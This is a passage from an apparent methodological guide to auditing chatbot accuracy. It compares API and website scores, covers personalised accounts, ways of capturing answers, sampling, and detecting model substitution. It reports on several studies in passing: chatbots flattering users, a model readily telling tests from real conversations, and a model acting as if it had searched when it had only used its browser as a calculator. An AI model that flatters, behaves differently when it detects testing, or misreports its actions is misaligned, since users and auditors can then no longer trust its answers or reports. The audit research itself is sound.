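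Providers' terms may forbid this automation, and some websites block it. In *FORGETMENOT*, a study of chatbots' memory, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) dropped Grok because its bot detection stopped their software from working reliably. They also dropped Mistral's assistant because its free version allowed only about 25 messages a day. When an audit excludes systems for these reasons, its results cover only the ones that are easy to automate.

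Software can also change the question or lose part of the answer without anyone noticing. One website turned long pasted questions into file attachments, so Wang and colleagues' software entered them another way. Gemini displays its answers bit by bit, so a program that reads the page too early saves only part of the answer. Jarin and colleagues reread the page until two consecutive readings matched.

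Wang and colleagues waited for two separate signs on the page that the answer was finished. If nothing appeared within 90 seconds, their software refreshed the page, and if the answer was still incomplete after ten minutes, it asked again in a new chat. They kept refusals and did not ask those questions again. Repeating a question until the chatbot answers makes it seem to refuse less often than it does.

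### Using the API

The API avoids most of these problems. The auditor can send thousands of questions quickly and choose the model by name. But a plain API request doesn't include any memory of the user or the hidden instructions that the provider adds on its website. Web search is also usually off unless the auditor switches it on, and without it the auditor can't fairly test questions about this week's news.

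API results are most useful when the product being tested also uses the API. For example, a bank might build its chatbot on an OpenAI model, but an auditor would still need the bank's instructions and documents to reproduce it. Harvey and colleagues discuss building such a copy when manual testing would be too slow, but advise against it unless the auditor knows both the underlying model and the hidden instructions. Even then, they recommend a small manual test of the real chatbot to check that the copy behaves the same way.

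A copy may also lack some of the original's tools. Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy, does arithmetic with a calculator. A copy without a calculator might get sums wrong that Khanmigo gets right, so the auditor would have to ignore the copy's arithmetic errors.

### How API and website scores differ

Wang and colleagues ran what they believe is the first large, controlled comparison of the two routes across several providers. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026 they tested seven systems:

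- GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT
- Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude
- Gemini 3 Flash in its "fast" and "thinking" modes

They cut nine benchmarks down to 1,458 prompts in total and gave each prompt to every system five times through the API and five times through the website, which produced about 102,000 answers. The scores below are averages for the seven systems. A rank correlation of 1 means that the systems rank in the same order on the API and the website, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

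| Benchmark | What it tests | API | Website | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Completing everyday scenes | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
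| BBQ | Reliance on stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Siding with whoever is asking | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, with gains ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking).

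The gaps on individual benchmarks varied much more. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% on WinoGrande through the API and 75% on the website. GPT 5.3 Instant did better on the website than through the API on HellaSwag, BBQ and AITA. The difference was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark.

Much of the average gap comes from AITA, which measures flattery rather than accuracy. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers described each dispute to the system twice, once from each side, and the system failed if it told both people they were in the right. Without AITA, the average gap is about 2.3 points.

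AA-Omniscience is probably the most relevant of the nine for an auditor of factual accuracy. Its gap averaged 3.9 points and ranged from 1.7 to 9.8 across systems. A smaller gap can also matter if a system makes few errors. On GSM8K, the drop from 98.7% to 97.0% more than doubles the error rate.

Test–retest agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the websites. Here too the largest gap was for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where agreement was 96% through the API but 78% on the website, so a single website run would be a poor guide to the model's usual score on that test.

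The rank correlations average 0.52, so a ranking made through the API often differs from one made on the websites. This is partly because many of the systems were almost tied. On MMLU they all scored between about 92% and 96%, and a change of a point or two was enough to reorder them. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, the order barely changed.

Wang and colleagues also say that switching from the API to the website can lower performance as much as going back a full model version, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In their API tests, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points, regardless of which scored higher. GPT 5.4 Thinking's average gap between API and website was similar, at 5.0 points. But the newer Instant model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would have raised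 most scores.

### What the researchers held constant

A fair comparison has to rule out other reasons why the two routes might give different answers. Wang and colleagues controlled for five:

- Routing. A provider may send different users' questions to different models. The researchers used one network, kept every account with a provider on the same plan, and rotated the five runs among the accounts.
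- Personalisation. They turned off memory and chat history, used a new browser profile for every run and opened a new chat for every question.
- Tools. They switched off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they began each prompt with a request not to search, on both routes.
- Timing. Their software prepared each question on all the systems and then submitted it everywhere within seconds, so that an update between two tests couldn't explain a difference.
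- Formatting. They reduced the answers from the websites to plain text and graded both sets with the same program.

They also ran the BBQ questions on four systems, using three accounts for each, to look for hidden differences in routing. Scores varied little between accounts except on ChatGPT, where they ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The paper's description of its method includes a control, starting a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes entering all 200 BBQ questions in a single session. The discrepancy probably matters little, because a separate run that definitely used new chats gave almost the same scores for both systems tested.

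These controls make the gap easier to interpret but make the test less like ordinary use. Many people leave memory and search on, and few have the ChatGPT Enterprise accounts the researchers used, so the total difference between a plain API request and a typical user's chatbot could be larger or smaller than 3.4 points.

### Trying to copy the website through the API

If hidden instructions or settings caused the gap, an auditor could add them to API requests instead of testing through the website. Wang and colleagues tried this on five of the systems, using published versions of the hidden instructions that may have been incomplete or out of date. Test–retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%.

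The instructions did not close the accuracy gap. The paper reports an average gap size of 6.5 points without them and 6.4 with them. Averaging the entries in its results table gives smaller gaps, 3.8 and 4.2 points, but the same conclusion. On AA-Omniscience, the instructions lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score from 63.1% to 55.5%, close to its website score of 53.3%. But on HellaSwag, they lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's score from 88% to 63%, further from its website score of 91%.

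The researchers also varied how randomly the models chose their words and how much they reasoned before answering. Randomness had no significant effect on accuracy, and the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. But they ran these tests only on BBQ and HellaSwag, not on WinoGrande, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. With reasoning switched off, GPT 5.4 scored 85% there through the API, so if the website used less reasoning than the API, that could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

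The websites and the API may also have served different checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. The researchers matched the names shown on the websites to the closest names in the API, but providers don't usually disclose which checkpoint produced a given answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between models rather than from the website.

### With web search available

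Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared answers from the website and the API, with search available on both. They put each of 117 real requests for product advice to ChatGPT and Gemini three times. Each time, they captured the website's answer and sent the same request through the API a fraction of a second later. Such requests have no single correct answer, so the researchers compared the websites that the answers displayed as sources.

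Overlap is the number of source sites that both answers displayed, divided by the number that either displayed. If two answers display three sites each and have one in common, the overlap is one in five, or 20%. The average overlap between ChatGPT's website and its API was 12.0%, and for Gemini it was 14.8%. In 61% of the ChatGPT pairs, the two answers had no sites in common.

Some of this difference is ordinary variation. Repeating a request on the same website gave an average overlap of only 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini, so these figures, rather than 100%, are the baselines for the 12.0% and 14.8%.

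The sites displayed as sources also differed consistently. Gemini was 44 percentage points more likely to display YouTube as a source through the API than on its website, and 29 points more likely to display Reddit. An auditor who tested groundedness through the API would often be checking pages that website users never saw.

### Gaps in the opposite direction

The size and direction of the gap between API and website scores depend on the system and on what the auditor measures, so an auditor can't estimate a website score by subtracting 3.4 points from the API score. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.7 through the API to 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 15.0 to 35.7.

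Klem and Peters measured how often chatbots flatter people or side with them when criticism is due. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek generally did this more on their websites than through their APIs. DeepSeek did the opposite on one measure, siding with both people in a dispute 43% of the time on its website and 82% through its API. Klem and Peters also cite a review of 113 studies of this behaviour, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

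Kirgis and colleagues found that two OpenAI models behaved differently through the API than on the ChatGPT website. Their simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudo-scientific ideas, and human graders looked for bad responses, such as flattery, harmful advice or treating a delusion as true. ChatGPT-4o responded badly almost twice as much through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse on the website. According to the researchers, OpenAI's documentation presents the two API models as a way to evaluate the ones in ChatGPT, so an auditor might reasonably have expected them to match. The study used only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

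They also compared their October 2025 API results with those from an August test that used the same prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good behaviour (such as challenging the user or suggesting outside help). By October the balance had reversed, although the API model had the same name both times. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a difference in testing method is unlikely to explain the change.

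An auditor who needs the API to ask questions at scale can put a random sample of them through both routes in the same week and report both scores. The gap between the scores applies only to that system, those questions and that week.

### Accounts with a history

A blank account represents a new user, but many people have used the same chatbot for months. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users and paid them $12 an hour to paste prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers. The researchers limited the study to 13 prompts because pilot participants had dropped out of longer surveys.

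The users received more varied answers than the API gave to the same prompts. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla in 93% of API answers but 35% of the answers users received. On one medical question, the users between them received all four possible answers. These results don't give an error rate for personalised chatbots, because the researchers deliberately chose benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied.

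Wang, Ho and Koyejo also simulated ten users by adding other people's past conversations, or a short user profile, to 514 MMLU questions sent through the API. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without history. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without history. Text from earlier conversations can evidently affect accuracy, but adding it to the prompt only approximates a chatbot's own memory, so the effect on real users may differ.

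To test that memory, an auditor has to build it up on the product itself. Jarin and colleagues did this for privacy research, using the chatbots' websites because the APIs had no long-term memory. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details such as health problems and family events, and revealed them to five chatbots in ordinary-looking conversations. Collecting the data took about 400 hours of running time over two months, partly because of usage limits. An accuracy auditor could similarly give one account the history of a retired nurse and another that of a student, then ask both the same medical questions. Two accounts could show that memory changes the answers, but not how often this happens to the public.

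A new account is safer than one whose memory has been cleared, because clearing may not return an account to its original state. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each personal detail. In the accounts that had never received phrases such as "remember this", ChatGPT still revealed the correct detail in 27% of its answers, Copilot in 24%, Claude in under 1% and Gemini in none.

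The list of memories a chatbot shows its user is also incomplete. Direct questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than the visible lists did. Anyone building a test account should save the full conversations, because the list won't include everything the chatbot may use.

### The collection record

An auditor can't go back and collect the same answer again, so every answer needs a record made at the time:

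| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time | Date, time and time zone when the question was sent and the answer finished |
| Place | Country and network, browser language and time zone, and any location sent to the API |
| Account | Logged in or out, new or used, and any earlier conversations or stored memories |
| Plan | Free, paid or business |
| Displayed model | The exact name on the screen, or "none shown" |
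| Settings | Website, app or API; search, memory, reasoning mode and custom instructions; every setting sent to the API |
| Prompt | The exact text, including spelling mistakes and added instructions, and whether it was typed or pasted |
| Full output | The saved page and a screenshot, or the complete API response |
| Sources | Every link, where it appeared in the answer, and a dated copy of the page |

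The website may not show which model is answering, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found when they used ChatGPT without logging in. They asked the chatbot, and it named gpt-5.6-luna, but they had no way to verify this. A model name given in a chatbot's answer belongs with the output, not in the field for the displayed model.

Sources need the most care because a product can present them in several places. AI Overviews place some links in the text and a longer list in a separate panel. ChatGPT's API returned an average of 37 pages per search but cited about three in the answer. An auditor who saves one of these lists should record which one it is, since counting every returned page as a citation would make the answer look far better sourced than it is.

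Wang and colleagues saved each complete web page and extracted the answer later. If an auditor discovers that the extraction program cut off the last line of some answers, the auditor can correct the mistake from the saved pages without asking the questions again, which matters because the chatbot might by then answer differently.

Auditors need to record failed attempts too, with the reason for each failure and the number of retries. Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 questions and 100 of them time out. If 810 of the other 900 answers are correct, the score is 90%. But if the questions that timed out were harder, and the chatbot would have answered only 60 of them correctly, its accuracy on the full set would have been 87%.

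## Capturing the answers that real users receive

An auditor testing a live system writes both the questions and the conversations around them, but real users bring more context. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. Their conversations averaged six exchanges, and in 35% of them the user revealed something personal, such as a location, a health problem or a detail about their family. An auditor who types "Can I take ibuprofen?" into an empty chat isn't testing the answer given to someone who mentioned kidney disease four messages earlier.

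ChatGPT saves facts from earlier chats, so users may not know what context accompanies their questions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined histories from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that users had not explicitly requested over 95% of the saved entries. Test accounts with invented histories only roughly imitate the saved context of real users.

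Test questions can also be easy to distinguish from real users' questions. When researchers at OpenAI asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the items from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Many of those items were exam problems or coding tasks, which are easier to spot than a question about ibuprofen. Capturing answers from real conversations avoids this problem, although the result doesn't show that models answer tests more accurately.

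### Where an auditor can record an answer

An answer starts at the provider's model, may pass through a deployer's software, and ends up on the user's screen. The auditor can record it at several points along the way:

| Method | Where the record comes from | Who must consent | What it misses | Who could alter it | Delay and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated history | The provider's stored copy, exported by the user | User | Deleted and temporary chats | Provider, user | Answers may be years old; one file holds a private history |
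| Browser extension | The page on the screen | User | Phone apps, hidden instructions | User, auditor | Redesigned pages break it; it may see other websites |
| Proxy on the device | The connection to the internet | Everyone who uses the device | What happens on the servers | User, auditor | May slow browsing; exposes passwords |
| Gateway log | The deployer's connection to the model | Deployer, and users unless the law gives another basis | Later changes to the answer | Deployer | Little delay; the deployer holds more private data |
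| Mirrored traffic | A copy the gateway sends to the auditor | As above, covering the transfer to the auditor | Later changes, and anything not copied | Deployer before copying, auditor after | Slows answers if the gateway waits; a second organisation holds the data |
| Provider's logs | The provider's servers | Provider, unless a court or regulator orders it; users as the law requires | Other companies' software, excluded customers | Provider | Months of negotiation; exposes many people at once |

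### Donated histories and browser extensions

To donate a history, a ChatGPT user opens the settings, chooses "Export Data" under "Data Controls" and downloads a file from an emailed link. The file contains the user's questions and ChatGPT's answers, with the time and the name of the model. Karnam and colleagues paid participants $5 for their conversations and collected 825,000 exchanges, some from as early as December 2022.

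Most of a person's chat history is irrelevant to any one audit. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental impact of chatbots, had participants run a program on their own exported files and report only the number of queries. An auditor interested in voting could similarly give people a program that picks out questions about elections, so that they wouldn't have to share the rest of their history.

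Consent forms also have to explain what happens if someone changes their mind. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a form stating that researchers couldn't delete a history after donation because they kept no link between the person and the data. Keeping no link protects donors' identities, but an auditor who wants to honour later deletion requests could instead give each donor a private code and keep the codes until a stated deadline.

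A browser extension records the page itself, so it can capture AI answers that people see without asking a chatbot, such as AI Overviews. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents an extension that saves Google and Bing results pages, including any AI summary, but doesn't yet record conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers tested it on demonstration tasks and intend it for supervised laboratory sessions, in which participants avoid personal accounts and private searches. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude many of the searches an accuracy auditor would most like to see.

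Browser extensions can collect far more than an audit needs. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) found that Merlin, a commercial AI assistant, collected medical records from a university health website and a social security number typed into a tax form. An auditor's extension should therefore run only on a fixed list of AI products.

### Decrypting traffic on the user's device

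Vekaria and colleagues studied Merlin and nine other browser assistants by intercepting their traffic. The method has four steps:

1. Install a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the browser and the internet. They used a free one called mitmproxy.
2. Add the proxy's certificate to those the browser trusts. Without it, the browser would warn that someone was intercepting the connection.
3. Use the assistant. The proxy decrypts each request and reply, records it, encrypts it again and sends it on.
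4. Save the session and extract the requests and replies with a program.

For nine of the ten assistants, the browser contacted the assistant company's server, which then contacted the model. The proxy could record traffic to and from the browser, but not what the company's server sent to the model. The requests included a model name, but that doesn't prove which model ran. Proving it would take other evidence, such as verification by secure hardware.

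To study privacy, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and checked whether other companies received the conversation (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). They state that they didn't judge whether the answers were correct. Three chatbots sent readable parts of both the question and the reply to a Microsoft analytics service. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used a modified browser that logs which script on a page reads the text.

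The same tools could supply answers for an accuracy test, but all three teams used accounts they controlled. Asking the public to install a proxy is a much bigger request, because the proxy can also read their email and banking data. Some phone apps also reject any certificate except the provider's own, which blocks the proxy. A proxy makes most sense on a spare device that a volunteer uses only for the AI product, although people may then ask the product different questions than they usually would.

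### Recording at the deployer's gateway

Many deployers send all their requests to a model through a gateway, a piece of software that can log them. Databricks' *How to monitor the quality of your external model on production traffic* describes this setup for an older product. The deployer chooses what share of the logged requests to evaluate and how often to run the evaluation. A 10% sample of 10,000 requests an hour gives about 1,000 answers an hour to evaluate.

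The gateway log can include the deployer's hidden instructions and any documents the deployer sent with the question, which no user could donate. But if the deployer's software later shortens the answer or puts a number in the wrong field, the log will contain a correct answer that the user never saw, so the auditor should compare some entries with screenshots of what users saw.

A hospital that keeps its own log could also remove embarrassing answers before an auditor arrives. With mirrored traffic, the gateway sends the auditor a copy of each question and answer. The hospital can't edit that copy later, but it still controls what the gateway copies. The auditor can check for gaps by asking a few questions through the hospital's public website and seeing whether they all appear among the copies, or by comparing the number of copies with the provider's usage records. The gateway shouldn't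 wait for the auditor's server to confirm each copy, because a fault in that server could then leave patients without answers.

### Logs from the provider

The best-known case of a provider handing over logs is a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The court rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. An accuracy auditor would also need to refuse such a selection, because measuring an error rate requires a sample of all the answers.

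To protect privacy, the court reduced the demand from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, required OpenAI to remove identifying details, and restricted how the parties could use the data (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). The sample was random, but it left out business, education and API customers and ended in November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). Even the newest conversations were therefore over a year old when the judge ruled, too old to measure ChatGPT's accuracy in 2026.

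The dates also matter because the system can change. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Combining logs from before and after such a change would mix the results of two different systems.

An outsider also has to trust that the provider hasn't left anything out, since someone who receives only a sample would struggle to notice missing records. CHIP Online's *Telif davasında tansiyon yükseldi* (2026) reports that in July 2026 The New York Times and the Daily News accused OpenAI of misleading the court about its chat logs. This is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit.

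Providers can test accuracy themselves using their own traffic. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran its models, with browsing enabled, on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access check the responses for factual errors. That model found major errors in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model and 22.0% of those from its predecessor, o3. The prompts are probably closer to everyday use than SimpleQA's questions, but outsiders can't examine them or repeat the test.

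### Finding the correct answers afterwards

After setting aside requests that have no checkable answer, the auditor draws a random sample of the remaining answers. This gives more weight to heavy users, who can dominate a dataset. In Zaman and Hoque's dataset, the median user had sent 427 prompts, but the average was over 1,000. The extra weight is fine if the auditor wants to know what share of answers are wrong. To know how often a typical user gets a wrong answer, the auditor should calculate each user's error rate and average the rates.

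The next step is to remove personal data, but this can also remove what an expert needs to check the answer. Zaman and Hoque's software replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic labels. That suited their study of privacy, but an expert can't check a voting deadline without knowing the state. An auditor could change "Tucson" to "a city in Arizona", and keep a patient's approximate age and medicines while removing their name and employer. Software will miss some personal details, so the experts need to sign confidentiality agreements. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people who review chats to improve OpenAI's models can still come across sensitive personal information.

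An expert should write the reference answer before seeing the system's answer, since a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive. If the question is months old, the expert may need to find the version of a law or guideline that applied when it was asked.

Some answers will remain impossible to check. The question may depend on a missing photo, an earlier conversation or a private fact, such as what a landlord said on the phone. Experts may also disagree on the right answer. The auditor should put these answers in a separate category and record why each one couldn't be checked, because dropping them could hide many errors.

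### A sample of 600 from 100,000 answers

Suppose a health service's chatbot gave 100,000 checkable answers in a month, and experts have time for 600. Only 3% of the answers concern doses of medicines, so a simple random sample would contain about 18 of them, too few to say much about the most dangerous errors. The auditor can instead use a stratified sample, which divides the log into groups and samples each one separately:

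| Topic | Answers in the log | Sampled | Wrong | Error rate | Answers each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and services | 80,000 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 400 |
| Symptoms and tests | 17,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 85 |
| Doses | 3,000 | 200 | 50 | 25% | 15 |

Seventy-six of the 600 answers are wrong, or 12.7%, but that isn't the chatbot's error rate, because the sample contains far too many questions about doses. The auditor has to weight each group by its share of the log:

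overall error rate = (0.80 × 3%) + (0.17 × 10%) + (0.03 × 25%) = 4.85%

The chatbot therefore gave an estimated 4,850 wrong answers that month, of which 750 were about doses.

Compared with a simple random sample of 600, taking equal numbers from each group raises the margin of error for the overall rate from 1.7 percentage points to about 2.0, but lowers it for doses from about 20 points to 6. If the overall rate matters most, the auditor should take more of the sample from the largest group.

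Answers that the experts couldn't check need the same weights. Each sampled appointment answer represents 400 answers in the log. If the experts couldn't check ten of the 194 appointment answers they didn't mark wrong, counting all ten as wrong would add 4,000 errors and raise the overall error rate from 4.85% to 8.85%. The auditor should report that range or spend more time on the ten answers.

A program can sort the log into topics before sampling. If it misfiles some questions, the overall estimate is still valid as long as the auditor calculates the weights from the same sorting. But the 25% would then apply to the answers that the program labelled as being about doses, which may differ slightly from the full set of answers about doses.

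### Who volunteers, and how they behave

Weights can correct for the auditor's choices more easily than for users' choices. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Only 237 (21%) donated chats, despite a $20 bonus, and they chose which ones to share. Donating required a browser extension and handling some files, so the researchers expected donors to be more comfortable with computers than other users.

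Volunteers like these could make a chatbot look more accurate than it is. If all users asked equally often, and 5% of the answers to donors and 10% of the answers to everyone else were wrong, the true error rate would be about 9%, but a test of the donated answers would measure 5%. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model of who donates to adjust some of their results. Such models can help when the survey covers the ways donors differ from other people, but they rely on assumptions that researchers can't confirm from the donated chats.

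The auditor's entry rules also narrow the sample. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over 90 days, and just four of their 300 participants were 65 or older. Health and finance were the most common topics, which suggests that people will share sensitive conversations when they donate whole histories. But the results can't show what the people who declined to take part had asked.

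People may also ask different questions if they know someone is recording. This is much less of a problem for old histories than for extensions and proxies, because users typed those questions before agreeing to donate them. Karnam and colleagues compared their data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who accepted publication in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Among frequent users, WildChat conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges and the donated histories averaged 6.0. Being observed might explain part of the difference, but WildChat users were also on a different website, which many may have used only for occasional tasks. A better test would compare the same person's questions before and after recording began.

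### Asking captured questions again

An auditor can combine captured and replicated queries by replaying captured questions on a live system. This lets the auditor test several products on the same real questions, or test a new version without collecting another log.

Williams and colleagues used replay to predict misbehaviour, rather than accuracy, in a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each replayed conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The least accurate prediction was for cases where a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

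The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. An outside auditor would probably have more trouble with these differences than OpenAI did. The study also left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

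Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and predicted OpenAI's real failure rates to within roughly a factor of three on average. That may be enough to tell rare failures from common ones, but it is too imprecise for most accuracy tests, since a predicted rate of 6% could mean a real rate anywhere from 2% to 18%. Predictions were much worse for the six failure categories that the researchers linked to more complex tasks than for the rest, and those six included "fabricated facts", the category closest to accuracy.

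Replaying captured questions can show an accuracy auditor how much the earlier conversation affects the answers. Through the API, the auditor can send each question twice to the same model, once alone and once with the earlier conversation. If 6% of the answers are wrong without the conversation and 9% with it, and the gap persists over repeated runs, the conversation is probably causing errors that a test with blank chats would miss. This is harder on a website, where the auditor can retype the user's messages but can't insert the chatbot's original replies, so the conversation may take a different course. Either way, the users who donated their conversations need to have agreed that the auditor may send their words to an AI company again, and the auditor has to update any reference answers that have changed since the user first asked.

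## Checking that the auditor and the public get the same model

An accuracy figure describes what the public gets only if the auditor's questions reach the same model as everyone else's. This can fail in three ways:

- Substitution: a reseller charges for one model but answers some or all requests with a cheaper one.
- Routing: a provider sends requests to different models or versions, depending for example on the user's plan or the question.
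- Special treatment: a company recognises the auditor's questions and handles them differently from the public's.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a cheaper one answers 70%, and a reseller sends 30% of requests to the cheaper one. An auditor testing the reseller will measure about 84%. That figure is right for the reseller's customers, but would be wrong if the auditor reported it as the accuracy of the model named on the bill. If a provider sends free users to the cheaper model more often than paying users, the result holds only for the auditor's type of account. If a company keeps the better model for auditors, the auditor will measure 90%, which is too high for everyone else.

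Substitution is mainly a risk with resellers, also called relays or gateways, which offer many companies' models through one connection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model for every request from replacing it for only some, and notes that either can result from a configuration mistake, cost control or misrepresentation. A bank that buys its chatbot's model through a reseller may not know that the model has been replaced. Asking the chatbot for its name doesn't reliably identify the model, because it can be given a hidden instruction to answer with any name.

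### Comparing an API with a trusted copy

If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, the auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the API's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a statistical test for this. Its null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the API and the copy produce each possible answer with the same probability. The test has five steps:

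1. Choose 100 prompts. The researchers took theirs from WildChat, so that they would look like ordinary traffic.
2. Send each prompt to the API once and to the local copy 100 times, with the same settings.
3. Score every answer by how unlikely its words are according to the copy. For each word, the copy ranks all the words that could come next, and the score is the average logarithm of the actual words' positions in those rankings.
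4. For each prompt, calculate the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than the API's answer. If 62 of them do, the API's answer has a rank of 0.62. A random number breaks ties.
5. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model as the local copy, its answer comes from the same distribution as the copy's answers, so its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model often uses words to which the copy assigns low probability, which pushes the ranks towards 1.

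To measure the unevenness, the researchers sort the ranks from lowest to highest and compare each with the position it would have if they were evenly spaced. For n prompts with sorted ranks r₁ to rₙ, the statistic is:

ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

An invented example with five prompts shows how it works:

| | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
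| API A | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| API B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

With five prompts, an API running the genuine model would score above about 0.44 only 5% of the time. So the auditor would reject the null hypothesis for API B but not for API A.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test caught a substitution, averaged over every possible share of replaced requests. Quantization, a common way to save money, stores a model's numbers less precisely. The test caught 4-bit versions of three small models 39% to 64% of the time on average. The 8-bit versions are closer to the originals, and for two of the models the test caught them about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate.

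They also tested commercial APIs, where Llama-3.2-3B failed in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another, but the test can't show why. A rival test that compares answers character by character flagged a Mistral model in every trial, because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

Honest providers also adjust the models they serve, usually without documenting it. They set how randomly a model picks its words, penalise repetition or add default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the rank-based test so that such adjustments would rarely trigger it. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test never detected a provider that answered 10% of them with another model.

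The paper's own method first fits one randomness setting to the whole batch of answers, to account for changes that affect all of them, and then counts the individual answers that are still very unlikely. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 APIs that appeared honest. When another model answered 10% of requests, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, but did much worse in the other three. In a test with ordinary user settings, it detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time when one company hosted it, but never when the answers came from the developer's own platform.

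### Fingerprints made of obscure facts

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can download GPT-6 Astra or Claude, so these tests don't work for the best-known chatbots. *KBF* (short for knowledge-boundary fingerprint; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's official API as the reference instead.

Most models can answer questions about common facts, and any model gives inconsistent answers about facts that are too obscure for it. Some questions of intermediate difficulty get the same answer from one model every time but often a different answer from other models. The answer can be wrong, because the test only checks whether a new answer matches the stored one. For example, one question for GPT-5.4 is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The stored answer is 126°C, and any answer within three degrees counts as a match.

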